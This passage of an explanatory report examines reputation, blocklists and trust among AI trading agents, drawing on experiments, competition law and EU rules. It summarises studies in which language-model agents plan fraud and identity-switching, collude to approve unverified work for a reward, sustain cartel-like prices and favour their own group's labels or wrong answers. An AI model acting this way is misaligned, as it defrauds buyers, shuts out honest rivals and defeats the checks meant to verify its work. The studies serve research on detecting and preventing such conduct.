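Cristodaro and colleagues counted Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains and found that activity fell by more than 90% within a month of the sanctions. It had barely recovered by June 2025, three months after the sanctions ended. The number of new users also fell by more than 90%. Part of the reason is that Tornado Cash hides each user among the others, so it protects each user less as others leave. The counts can't show how much of the drop came from fear of the law and how much from fear that other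 services would refuse anyone who had used Tornado Cash, but they do show that the effects of a penalty may continue after it is lifted.

### Software that spreads suspicion

TRM's data recorded direct contact with a known service. Other software estimates how suspicious traders are from their trading partners. Pandit, Chau and colleagues built such a system, *NetProbe*, for online auctions. Fraudsters used accomplices, who traded normally with honest people to earn good ratings and then praised the fraudsters. NetProbe treats each user as a point in a network of past sales and estimates whether they are a fraudster, an accomplice or honest. It uses a method called belief propagation, in which each user's estimate affects those of their trading partners, and the process repeats until the estimates settle.

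NetProbe rates a user linked to a fraudster as more likely to be an accomplice, not simply as another fraudster, and it rates a user who trades mainly with honest users as more likely to be honest. On artificial networks of up to 7,000 users, it caught more than 90% of the fraudsters, and more than 90% of the users it flagged were fraudulent. In a test on nearly 66,000 eBay users, Carnegie Mellon University reports, it found ten known fraudsters, more than a dozen probable ones and several dozen apparent accomplices. Each user's true role was known in the artificial networks, but on eBay someone would have had to investigate the apparent accomplices to learn how many were honest sellers with bad customers.

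False alarms are a bigger problem when fraud is rare. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026) describes a system that flags the most suspicious 0.1% of blockchain addresses. On three blockchains whose known cases it had not trained on, it caught between 82% and nearly 100% of them. On a hypothetical blockchain with 100 million addresses, 10,000 of them criminal, flagging 0.1% would produce 100,000 alerts. If the system caught 86% of the criminal addresses, 8,600 alerts would be correct and 91,400 would be false, so a flagged address would have only about a 9% chance of being criminal. That is still 860 times the rate among all addresses, so an alert is a good reason to investigate an address, though not a strong enough one to refuse to deal with it.

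High accuracy can also mislead if the test itself defines guilt by association. Uddin (2026), in *Who Sent It or How It Moved?*, examined Elliptic2, a set of 121,810 small groups of Bitcoin transfers that researchers use to test money-laundering detectors. Its makers labelled a group suspicious if money passed through it from a criminal source to a legitimate service, whatever the people in between knew. Uddin compared a full detector with a simple lookup of how often the same senders had sent money into suspicious groups before. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.02, the detector scored 0.975 and the lookup 0.954. Recognising the sender was almost enough to match the detector's score, so the detector had hardly needed to learn how laundering works.

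When Uddin tested the detector mostly on senders from outside its training data, its score fell to 0.746. Without any information about senders, it scored only 0.186. In a second collection, Elliptic++, the sender's history alone scored 0.340, but the features of the transactions still scored 0.883 with unfamiliar senders. So some detectors do learn from conduct, and a marketplace can check whether its own does by testing it on unfamiliar traders. Many sellers' agents will be new, and a detector that relies on familiar names would be little help to the retailer in judging them.

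## How AI agents treat group labels in experiments

The retailer's agent runs on a language model, and nobody has written down how much weight that model gives to the name of a seller's deployer or platform. Researchers find out by giving a model the same choice with different labels and comparing its choices. Most of these experiments are games without trade, so they can reveal a tendency that an agent might also show in a market, but not how much that tendency would cost a buyer.

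### Sharing points with a team

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) built about 4,400 small societies of agents running on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the standard version, each society had eight agents in two teams with meaningless names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own team and a member of the other, and a log recorded what it gave and received. Each agent then made several separate decisions about one candidate from each team. Chen measured favouritism as the points for the team-mate minus the points for the outsider, so an agent that gave the team-mate 7 and the outsider 2 scored 5.

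In earlier studies of this kind, the agent had to give all its points away. Chen added a version in which it could keep them, and the labels had less effect. With no shared history, a label alone led twelve of the OpenAI models to favour their own side by a median of about 6 points when they had to give every point away, and about 2 when they could keep points. The retailer's agent spends real money, so the version that lets agents keep points is closer to its situation.

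The behaviour the agents had watched then affected their favouritism more than the label did. After ten rounds of play, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models showed about 3.5 to 8 points more favouritism than with the label alone. In 13 models, the favouritism extended to strangers who carried a team's label but had never played.

Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones to find out what in the history caused this. When the log showed everyone splitting points evenly, favouritism nearly disappeared. When it showed the agent's own team favouring the other side, agents on all fifteen models also favoured the other side. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after real play, but it favoured its own team by 5.6 points after an invented history in which each team had favoured its own members.

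In one invented history, two individuals behaved differently from their groups. Each team had favoured its own members, but this team-mate had always been stingy to the agent and this outsider had always been generous. The last column of the table shows the results for six of the models. A negative number means that the agent favoured the outsider.

| Model | Label alone, giving is free | Label alone, giving has a cost | Added by ten rounds of play | Stingy team-mate against generous outsider |
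|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −4.0 |

The individual's record outweighed the team in the 11 stronger OpenAI models, while the team outweighed the record in the four smallest (GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini). The prompt for this test left out the candidates' team labels, although the log still contained them. When Chen put the labels back, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave slightly more to the stingy team-mate. A retailer that runs its agent on a small, cheap model therefore can't count on a seller's good record to outweigh its platform's bad reputation.

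The size of these effects also depends on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt as plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini. Only nine OpenAI models kept an effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings that Chen tried.

### One cheat or a hostile team

Two of Chen's later experiments seem to conflict. In one, a team-mate was caught cheating, and agents went on treating the rest of the team almost as before. In the other, two team-mates mistreated the agent for five rounds while the rest of the team went along with it, and on most models the agent stopped giving to the others.

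| | A team-mate cheats | Two team-mates mistreat the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Not the agent | The agent itself |
| Rest of the team | Takes no part | Goes along with it |
| Points for the culprits | Fall to 0 on 14 of 15 models | About 0 on 14 of 15 models |
| Giving to uninvolved members | Favouritism changes by less than 1 point on 14 of 15 models | Collapses on 12 of 15 models |

Agents that turned away from their team mostly kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points and did not give more to the other team.

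Chen attributes the difference to what the agents had seen the team do. One member's act changes that member's reputation, but agents infer how a group behaves from conduct they see repeatedly, and a team that goes along with mistreatment has shown how it behaves. The best support for this comes from what restored the agents' favouritism towards the team. On GPT-5.6 Terra, it stood at 2.3 points fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended. It reached 6.1 if the culprits had apologised, 6.9 if they had returned the points they took, and 9.3 if the rest of the team had publicly reprimanded them.

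But besides the team's response, the experiments differ in that only one made the agent the victim. Chen also had agents watch a team-mate suffer the same treatment, and their stated attachment to the team fell about half as much as the victim's. That doesn't settle the question, because the cheating scandal also lowered stated attachment on 12 models but left giving unchanged. A cleaner test would measure how many points an onlooker gives to uninvolved members.

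If Chen's explanation is right, a platform could protect its honest sellers by publicly expelling a fraudulent seller, because the retailer's agent would then be less likely to treat that seller as typical of the platform. Agents on the stronger models were wary of newcomers even without a scandal. On 11 of the 15 models, agents gave about 1 point to a team-mate that had switched from another team and about 9 to an established member.

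### Factions among models from different companies

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) used the names of real model families, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, as labels. Each group had 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In one game the agents had to elect a leader with three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In the other they voted to remove one another until only a few remained, and each removal required about two-thirds of the votes. Each round, every agent cast a vote and sent a message to two others of its choice. The whole group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by siding with its own family.

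The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that followed one another's votes, and measured how closely the clusters matched the labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Without labels, the match was at most 0.08. With true labels, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in the elections and from 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game. The researchers also shuffled the labels, so that a Qwen agent might appear to itself and everyone else as Gemma. The match with the labels hardly changed in the removal game and weakened somewhat in the elections, and the clusters matched the false labels much more closely than the true families. Colour labels had as strong an effect as company names, so the models' opinions of particular companies can't be the main cause.

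Factions made agreement harder. In an election with twelve agents, nine had to vote for the same candidate, and no family had more than four members. The table shows how often groups reached nine votes.

| Game | Agents | No labels | True labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electing a leader | 9 | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Electing a leader | 12 | 99% | 86% | 96% |
| Electing a leader | 25 | 99% | 84% | 85% |
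| Removing members | 9 | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| Removing members | 12 | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Removing members | 25 | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Del Giudice and colleagues report that true labels cut the success rate from 96% to 81%, averaged over the first five rows. Groups with true labels also took about 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text. The result was similar in a version with science questions, where nine agents elected a leader with the right answer 82% of the time without labels and 75% with them.

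Agents in these games gave up nothing by backing their own model family, and Chen found that a bare label had the largest effects in choices of that kind. The models were also fairly small. The retailer's agent would get worse or more expensive work if it favoured its own family, so the loss of 15 percentage points is a warning for companies that mix models in one team but a much weaker guide to how agents will choose sellers.

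### Wrong answers from one's own group

A buyer's agent may also ask other agents what they know about a seller. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested how far a group label affects whether a model believes what others tell it. They gave twelve open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with replies from seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The participants had no group label, the same label as the model, or a different one. The groups were based on colour, on being an AI or a human, or on model family. The table shows how often a model gave up its own answer for the wrong one, averaged over the three kinds of group.

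| Who gives the wrong answer | Model answers at once | Model reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Seven participants with no label | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Seven from the model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Seven from another group | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Seven from its own group, while one outsider gives the right answer | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Seven from another group, while one member of its own group gives the right answer | 5.2% | 3.9% |

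People are much more susceptible to group labels than AI agents are. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which people went along with an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% of the time when it came from another.

The fourth row is the most worrying for a market, because a single outsider who told the truth made models more likely to follow their own group's mistake. An honest warning about a seller might backfire in the same way if it came from an agent labelled as an outsider. In the third row, the models discounted the outsiders' answer without checking it, and they might have done the same to a correct one, so that result isn't evidence of better judgement.

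Asking the models to reason step by step halved their errors and removed most of the differences between groups. Small differences remained for the colours, and the difference in the last row also remained. But reasoning costs money, and Soffer and colleagues expect operators to send routine queries to small models that answer without reasoning first. The agents that make x402's tiny payments may well run on such models.

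Kim and colleagues found that agents from the same developer also tend to make the same mistakes. If these agents also believe one another too readily, a shared error about a seller could go unchallenged, but the evidence that they do is weak. Ten of the twelve models followed wrong answers from their own family more often than wrong answers from participants with no label, but the average increase, from 13.3% to 16.4%, was not statistically significant.

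Credentials had a larger effect than groups. Models adopted the seven participants' wrong answer 19.6% of the time when the researchers described the participants as "safety-aligned", compared with 6.2% when the researchers described them as lacking that status. The models had no evidence for the credential. Louck and colleagues saw a similar effect from valid signatures.

A model's stated trust is a poor guide to its choices. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms, and all eight rated the humans higher. They then showed the models ten predictions by each, along with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better predictor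 in half of the trials. The models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks, and did so in 70% of trials in one task. The retailer would therefore learn little by asking its agent whether it favours certain sellers, and would need to check what the agent buys.

### How models judge those who serve cheats

A label can also come from a seller's past customers. Image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning are rules for assigning reputations, and they lead to different judgments of a trader who serves or refuses someone in bad standing. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested which of these rules language models apply. They wrote 43,200 short scenes in which one person gives or refuses another something such as money or food, and asked 21 models whether the first person now deserved a good or bad reputation.

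All but one of the models judged it good to help partners in good standing and bad to refuse them. Most approved of helping partners in bad standing but differed over refusing them, which puts these models somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, two other models leaned partly towards shunning, and two followed no consistent rule. Most of the models would therefore not rate the data-cleaning seller lower for doing 30 jobs for a dishonest broker, but some would do so if it turned the broker away.

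Pires and colleagues then simulated populations that used each rule and whose members copied the most successful behaviour. With public reputations, cooperation was about 0.96 out of 1 under rules close to stern judging, 0.75 near simple standing, 0.51 near image scoring and 0.24 near shunning. Llama 3.3 70B's rule, which had produced the most cooperation of those compared, produced almost none when each member kept its own opinions, as the theory of stern judging predicts. Agents that run on different models would disagree about some traders even if they all saw the same events.

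Being told that the goal was to maximise cooperation moved every model the researchers tried towards image scoring, a rule that ignores the partner's reputation. An operator could use such an instruction to stop its agent from blaming sellers for their customers, but would have to test it on the model in use. The 21 models studied date from early 2025 or before, and newer versions within a family often applied a different rule from older ones. Nearly all 21 also judged people somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested.

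### Gossip among agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied a richer alternative to ERC-8004's numerical ratings, in which agents describe one another's conduct in public comments. In their main game, two agents meet, and one can give up an amount c to give the other a larger amount b. The two never meet again, so the recipient cannot return the favour. Afterwards the recipient comments on what the other did, in one of five tones from praise to criticism.

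An agent that helps pays c now and may receive b from somebody else in the next round. If it values a point next round at γ times a point today, helping can pay when:

γ × b ≥ c

This holds only if others refuse to help an agent with a bad reputation and the game has no known last round. If the last round is known, nobody has a reason to help in it, so nobody has a reason to protect a good reputation in the round before, and so on back to the start.

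In games with no fixed end, agents on six of eight models never helped anyone when there was no gossip. With gossip, agents helped 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. When the game had a known end, the models built for reasoning mostly stopped helping, as the theory predicts, while some ordinary chat models kept helping.

Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that never helped, but praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. On most models the honest agents still earned more than the two liars, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted what didn't fit. This is encouraging, but a large group of Sybils would be a much greater threat than two liars, and a new buyer has no experience to compare the gossip with.

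Written comments also worked better than bare scores. Cooperation fell sharply when the researchers replaced the comments with a 0 or a 1 without saying which was good. Even after the researchers explained the code, several models did worse than they had with comments. ERC-8004's ratings have the same problem because they have no common scale.

### Experiments with buyers and sellers

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o agents as both the buyers and the sellers in a market. A seller made $4 by selling a good product honestly, $1 by selling a poor product honestly, and $6 by selling a poor product as a good one, which cost the buyer $4. Buyers saw each seller's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from earlier rounds. In a second version, a seller could also stake $8 on its claim that a product was good. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge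 the claim and take the stake if the claim was false.

A false claim with a stake earns the seller 6 − 8p, where p is the chance of a challenge, so honesty pays better once p is above 25%. The option of a stake changed the market considerably:

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and optional stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
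| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

False sales fell from about 13% of the total to 3%. The sellers' plans in the market with ratings alone help explain why ratings were not enough. When asked before they acted, all of them said they planned to cheat when the market was about to close, and in 63% of cases they said they planned to come back under a new identity after ruining the old one.

The result is less certain than it looks because each figure is an average of only five runs, and the market always found out the truth when a buyer challenged a seller, which no real market can do for leaked addresses. In a later set of runs, sellers could message one another and faced financial pressure. False sales in the market with ratings alone then averaged between 7 and 10 per run, fewer than the market with stakes had in the main experiment. Stakes reduced them to 1 or none when the pressure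 came from debt or higher fees, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 during a price war.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft team simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers ordered from 300 restaurants or building contractors. The agents searched a directory, asked sellers about prices and amenities, received offers and paid. Every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, which gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage from replying quickly as from making a better offer. Longer lists of search results also led to worse choices. When the list grew from three results to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

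These models are about a year and a half old or more, and newer ones may choose more carefully. But an agent that takes the first tolerable offer gives little weight to anything else, including who vouches for the seller. In such a market, whoever selects and ranks the sellers in search results may matter more than any label. Neither market experiment tested whether buyers favour sellers from a particular platform or deployer. A new experiment could combine Chen's invented histories with the priced market of Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, and measure how much extra a buyer pays to stay with a familiar name.

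### Hiding labels from agents

As a simple remedy, Del Giudice and colleagues propose showing agents only what bears on the task, such as what another agent can do. The program that coordinates the agents would keep a record of who built each one, so the operator could still trace faults and hold someone responsible. In their experiment, none of the twelve settings without labels produced factions.

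*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents given invented personalities accepted the same wrong answer more often from an agent with a similar personality. The bias came closest to zero when the researchers removed the personality descriptions. Where that isn't possible, the best of the three instructions they tested was to judge arguments only on their merits.

The remedy is easy to apply when one company runs all the agents and the program that coordinates them. In an open market, it conflicts with the identity checks that let a buyer hold the seller's deployer responsible. Soffer and colleagues recommend that someone outside the conversation verify every identity that agents claim, because an attacker could otherwise exploit a model's bias by claiming to belong to the model's group.

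The retailer could meet both aims by having ordinary software, instead of the language model, check the deployer's name. The software would verify the deployer's signature, look up complaints and insurance, estimate each seller's chance of fraud, and drop any above the 9.1% limit. The agent would then choose among the remaining sellers by price, samples and past work, without seeing who deployed them.

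Chen ran a test in which the candidates appeared under new random names with no team labels, and the favouritism vanished in 14 of 15 models. But the agents could no longer connect a candidate with its past behaviour, so they could not have rewarded a generous one or avoided a cheat. So sellers would still need permanent pseudonyms, like those a registry could give deployers to protect their privacy.

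Some associations are worth telling the agent about. If an agent leaked a customer list last week, the retailer has good reason to avoid other agents with the same configuration. The checking software could report the leak as a fact about the configuration, without naming a company. It would also have to remove company names from the sellers' own descriptions, because any seller with a famous deployer will want to mention it.

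Hiding group labels from an agent shifts the judgement to whoever writes the checking software, who decides which complaints count and how much a platform's history matters. A crude rule could exclude more honest sellers than a biased agent would. The advantage of software is that the retailer can read the rule and apply it the same way to everyone.

Before going to this trouble, the retailer can test whether its agent needs it. It could give the agent the same set of offers many times, swap the deployers' names between them, and count how often the choice follows the name. Del Giudice and colleagues used false labels on the same principle. Favouritism varied so much between models, and even between wordings of one prompt, that the retailer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

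## When shared refusals shut out rivals and newcomers

A seller that one retailer's checking software wrongly rejects can look for other customers, but it may have none left if hundreds of retailers use the same blocklist. That risk is why a shared list deters fraud so well, as the threat of a shared refusal did among the Maghribi traders in Greif's account.

Sellers who want to keep prices high can use the same arrangement. Suppose five data-cleaning firms agree to charge $60 for a job that costs them $35. A newcomer that charged $40 would take most of their customers. But if buyers hire only sellers that an established firm vouches for, the five can keep the newcomer out by refusing to vouch for it. A group that punishes cheats and a cartel that protects its prices both need members who share information about outsiders and turn them away together, even when a deal would be profitable.

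### What honest newcomers pay

Newcomers can be at a disadvantage even if nobody is trying to exclude them. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a market where anyone can get a new identity for free. Participants meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each period, some participants leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see an identity's history, but nobody can tell a newcomer from a cheat with a new name.

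If everyone trusted newcomers, a cheat could take its 2 points, change its name and start again. The established participants therefore cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers have to accept it, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. In a large market where a tenth of participants leave each period, their formula makes established participants cheat about 58% of the newcomers they meet. This is just enough to make a new name unprofitable:

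- A newcomer has a 90% chance of meeting an established participant, and being cheated leaves it 2 points worse off than cooperation would. Its expected dues are 0.9 × 0.585 × 2, or about 1.05 points.
- An established participant expects to gain 0.1 × 0.585 × 1, or about 0.06 points per period, by cheating newcomers.
- A cheat that returns as a newcomer gives up both amounts, or 1.11 points. It has a 90% chance of still being in the market, so the average cost is 1 point, which is exactly what it gained by cheating.

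An honest newcomer stays for ten periods on average and recovers about half of its dues by cheating later newcomers. Its net loss is about 0.53 of a possible 10 points. A newcomer that leaves after one period ends up slightly worse off than if it had never joined.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement in a large market does much better than this if participants occasionally make mistakes. Everyone could instead threaten to stop cooperating for good after a single act of cheating, which would make dues unnecessary. But somebody in a large market makes a mistake in almost every period, so cooperation would soon end.

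In the market for data cleaning, a new name would have to cost at least $35, the amount a seller saves by doing no work. That equals the profit on seven honest jobs. A new seller might pay this by charging less at first, as new sellers on eBay did. In Friedman and Resnick's model, these dues are only as high as needed to deter cheats. But established participants collect the dues, so in a real market they would have a reason to demand more, especially if high dues also kept competitors away.

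An entry fee could replace the dues, but it has to be high enough to deter the richest participants. In Friedman and Resnick's example, wealthy participants care only a hundredth as much about money as poor ones do. By the same reasoning as before, the fee would have to be worth about 111 points to a poor participant. Poor participants can expect to earn only 10 points in the market, so they would never join.

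They prefer to issue each person only one certificate per market. The issuer checks the person's identity but signs the certificate without seeing the pseudonym on it, much as someone could sign a paper sealed in an envelope with carbon paper. Buyers can then trust newcomers without knowing their names. For AI agents, the certificate would have to go to the person or company behind them, and a fraudster who could set up companies for $200 each could collect several.

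### Low expectations that fulfil themselves

Newcomers who belong to a distrusted group may face a worse problem. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models employers who hire from two equally able groups of workers. Workers decide whether to pay for training, and employers see only an imperfect test of whether they did. If employers expect few members of a group to be trained, they demand stronger evidence from all of them. Training then benefits members of that group less often, so fewer get it, which confirms the employers' expectation.

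The same could happen to a new platform for sellers' agents. Suppose a seller earns $100 a month if a buyer hires it, and 95% of sellers could make their agents reliable by spending $40 a month on testing. The other 5% would have to spend more than $100. Buyers give every agent a short test with these results:

| Agent | Clear pass | Unclear | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 20% | 80% | 0% |
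| Unreliable | 0% | 40% | 60% |

If buyers expect the platform's agents to be reliable, they hire any agent that doesn't fail. Spending the $40 then raises a seller's chance of being hired from 40% to 100%, which is worth $60, so 95% of sellers spend it. About 2.6% of the agents with unclear results are unreliable, well below the retailer's limit of 9.1%, so buyers are right to hire them.

If buyers expect the agents to be unreliable, they hire only after a clear pass. Spending $40 then raises an agent's chance of being hired from zero to 20%, which is worth only $20, so no agent spends it. Every agent on the platform is therefore unreliable, and the buyers' expectation is again correct. In Tirole's model, a burst of cheating created the trap. Here the trap can form without anyone cheating first, and a blocklist that excluded the whole platform would appear accurate for as long as it lasted.

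One remedy is to pay buyers to try sellers from the distrusted group. In laboratory experiments, hiring subsidies of various sizes and durations practically eliminated discrimination (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018, *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*). In theory, though, such policies can backfire. *Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) explains that in Coate and Loury's model the stereotype may either disappear or persist, and it calls the second outcome "patronising". If buyers hired the platform's agents regardless of their test results, sellers would have no reason to spend the $40.

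A better test would avoid this. If reliable agents got a clear pass half the time, the investment would be worth $50 even to distrusted sellers. Most of them would invest, and buyers would then see evidence that their low expectations were wrong.

### Boycotts in American law

Competition law has had to separate useful refusals from harmful ones for more than a century. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A retailer acting alone can normally refuse to deal with a seller for any reason, but if several retailers agree to refuse the same seller, they have formed a group boycott, which may be illegal.

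In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914), associations of lumber retailers sent their members lists of wholesalers who also sold directly to consumers. The members had not promised to stop buying from those wholesalers, but the Supreme Court inferred that the lists were meant to make them stop, and it ruled against the associations. The wholesalers were listed because they competed with the retailers, not because they had cheated anyone. A shared blocklist of agents would run a similar risk if it included sellers for undercutting the members' prices or bypassing their platform, even if each buyer was free to ignore it.

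In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement manufacturers shared information about fraud through their trade association. The manufacturers sold builders cement for particular jobs under contracts that protected the builder if prices rose. Some builders signed contracts with several manufacturers for the same job, and when prices rose they ordered far more cement than the job needed. The association investigated such contracts and reported them to its members, who could then refuse the extra deliveries. It also circulated the names of customers with overdue debts. The Court found this lawful because the members had shared facts and had not agreed on whom to supply.

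By analogy, retailers could tell one another that an agent took $40 and delivered nothing, then each decide how to respond. It is less clear how a court would treat hundreds of retailers that all installed the same software, knowing it would automatically refuse every agent on the list, because they would have shared the decision as well as the facts. A list that reports what happened and lets each buyer set its own threshold is therefore legally safer than one that labels agents "blocked".

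In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange's duty to regulate its members might justify some shared refusals to deal, but not one imposed without notice or a chance to respond. Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer who did not belong to the exchange, depended on private telephone lines to member firms for quick access to prices and trading partners. The exchange ordered its members to disconnect him, gave no reason and refused him a hearing. A large directory gives sellers' agents similar access today.

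The Court later held that a lack of procedure does not by itself make an expulsion illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without explanation, notice or a hearing. The Court said that courts should normally judge such an expulsion by its effects on competition. They could find it illegal without examining those effects only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that firms needed to compete.

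This distinction helps in judging agents that accept only one another's vouchers. If ten retailers in a market of thousands do this, the sellers they turn away can find other customers, and the retailers may get better service. A group that includes most buyers, or that controls the only directory they search, could put an honest seller out of business, so it would need a much better justification for its refusals.

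### Shared scores in Europe

In *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006), the European Court of Justice considered a register that would let Spanish lenders share information about whether their customers repaid loans. The court held that such a register does not, in principle, restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot use the register to identify one another, and all lenders can use it on non-discriminatory terms. The lenders also had to make their own decisions about each customer. The court accepted that some borrowers might pay more or be refused credit, since borrowers as a whole could still benefit.

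Agents' public records do not easily meet the condition about identities. A lender that could see which rival had made each loan could work out the rival's strategy. On a public blockchain, anyone can see which wallet paid a seller and how much, and can often work out who owns the wallet. A registry could avoid this by hiding buyers' names and the prices they paid, but that would make it harder to check whether a reviewer was a real customer. The condition about access suggests that a group of established sellers should share its record of customers' fraud with newcomers who need it to compete.

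The European Union's AI Act also limits how people use scores. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban applies to private companies as well as governments.

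If a freelancer's data-cleaning agent delivers late, a marketplace could lower the freelancer's score, but lowering it because of the freelancer's friends on social media would risk breaking the law. Excluding the freelancer from unrelated markets over one botched $40 job could also be unlawful.

Companies have less protection because the ban covers the scoring of natural persons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban generally doesn't apply to a company's score unless that score combines judgments of individual people and directly affects them. A sole trader may therefore be able to challenge a score that an incorporated rival could not, even if both run the same agent. A company on an unfair blocklist would have to rely mainly on competition law or its contract with the marketplace.

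### Experiments on collusion

These rules assume that somebody decided to share a list or refuse a rival. AI agents might also learn to collude without instructions, and researchers have tested this mostly with prices.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested something closer to vouching. Two agents had to verify each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy, and a reward gave them a reason to approve it anyway. Pairs that had begun approving unverified work sometimes continued after learning that the reward had ended, and this happened on all three models tested. When a new agent replaced one member of a pair, the remaining member still approved some unverified work. The newcomer did so only if the reward was still in place, in which case the pair began colluding again.

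Erasing the agents' memories ended the collusion in every case. Letting them check the work properly also ended it. Expelling one member of a ring of agents that vouch for each other may therefore do little if the others keep the habit and the reward. Some marketplaces already use evaluator agents to decide when escrow should pay a seller, and Mao and colleagues warn that a compromised evaluator creates a new way to attack such deals. Cahyono's results suggest making sure evaluators can inspect the work before looking for conspiracies among them.

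#### High prices without enforcement

Cartel-like prices don't prove that agents are enforcing a cartel. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, made two copies of a simulated market and forced one agent to cut its price in one of them. For example, if both agents charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, an agent enforcing the cartel might also drop to 1.63 to make the cut unprofitable. In the other copy, where neither agent is forced to cut its price, it should keep charging 1.81. Even a firm interested only in its current profit will partly follow a rival's cut, and Tran and Yu allowed for this.

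Researchers trained small models against different rivals. Some learned to keep prices high against a rival that copied their last price, and others learned to match the cuts of a rival that cheated. Both kinds could earn the same cartel profits when paired with copies of themselves, but the first kind ignored price cuts, and the second enforced the high price in only four of nine training runs. Of nine pricing agents that were prompted but not trained this way, only one punished a cut.

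*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts an earlier study in which agents wrote about fearing price wars and lowered their prices after their rivals did. Tran and Yu question this evidence. They argue that prices can move together without any punishment, and they found that most agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

#### Mixing models

Using different models doesn't reliably prevent high prices either. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four firms in a market where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Each firm ran a small, cheap model from one of four providers, and the agents could not communicate. When all four ran the same model, Claude agents gained 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, Gemini agents 72%, DeepSeek agents 24% and GPT agents none, because their prices drifted too high. Markets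 that mixed Gemini with one other model were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets, while those with Claude were less so.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also found that agents of different sizes could keep prices high, with the larger model setting a price and the smaller one following. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded more when they could talk to one another.

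Lee's market shows why established sellers might want to exclude a discounter. If three firms charge the monopoly price and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth firm's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each other firm's profit falls from 0.20 to 0.08. But the experiment fixed the number of firms, so the others had no way to exclude the discounter.

#### Exclusion in the vending-machine tests

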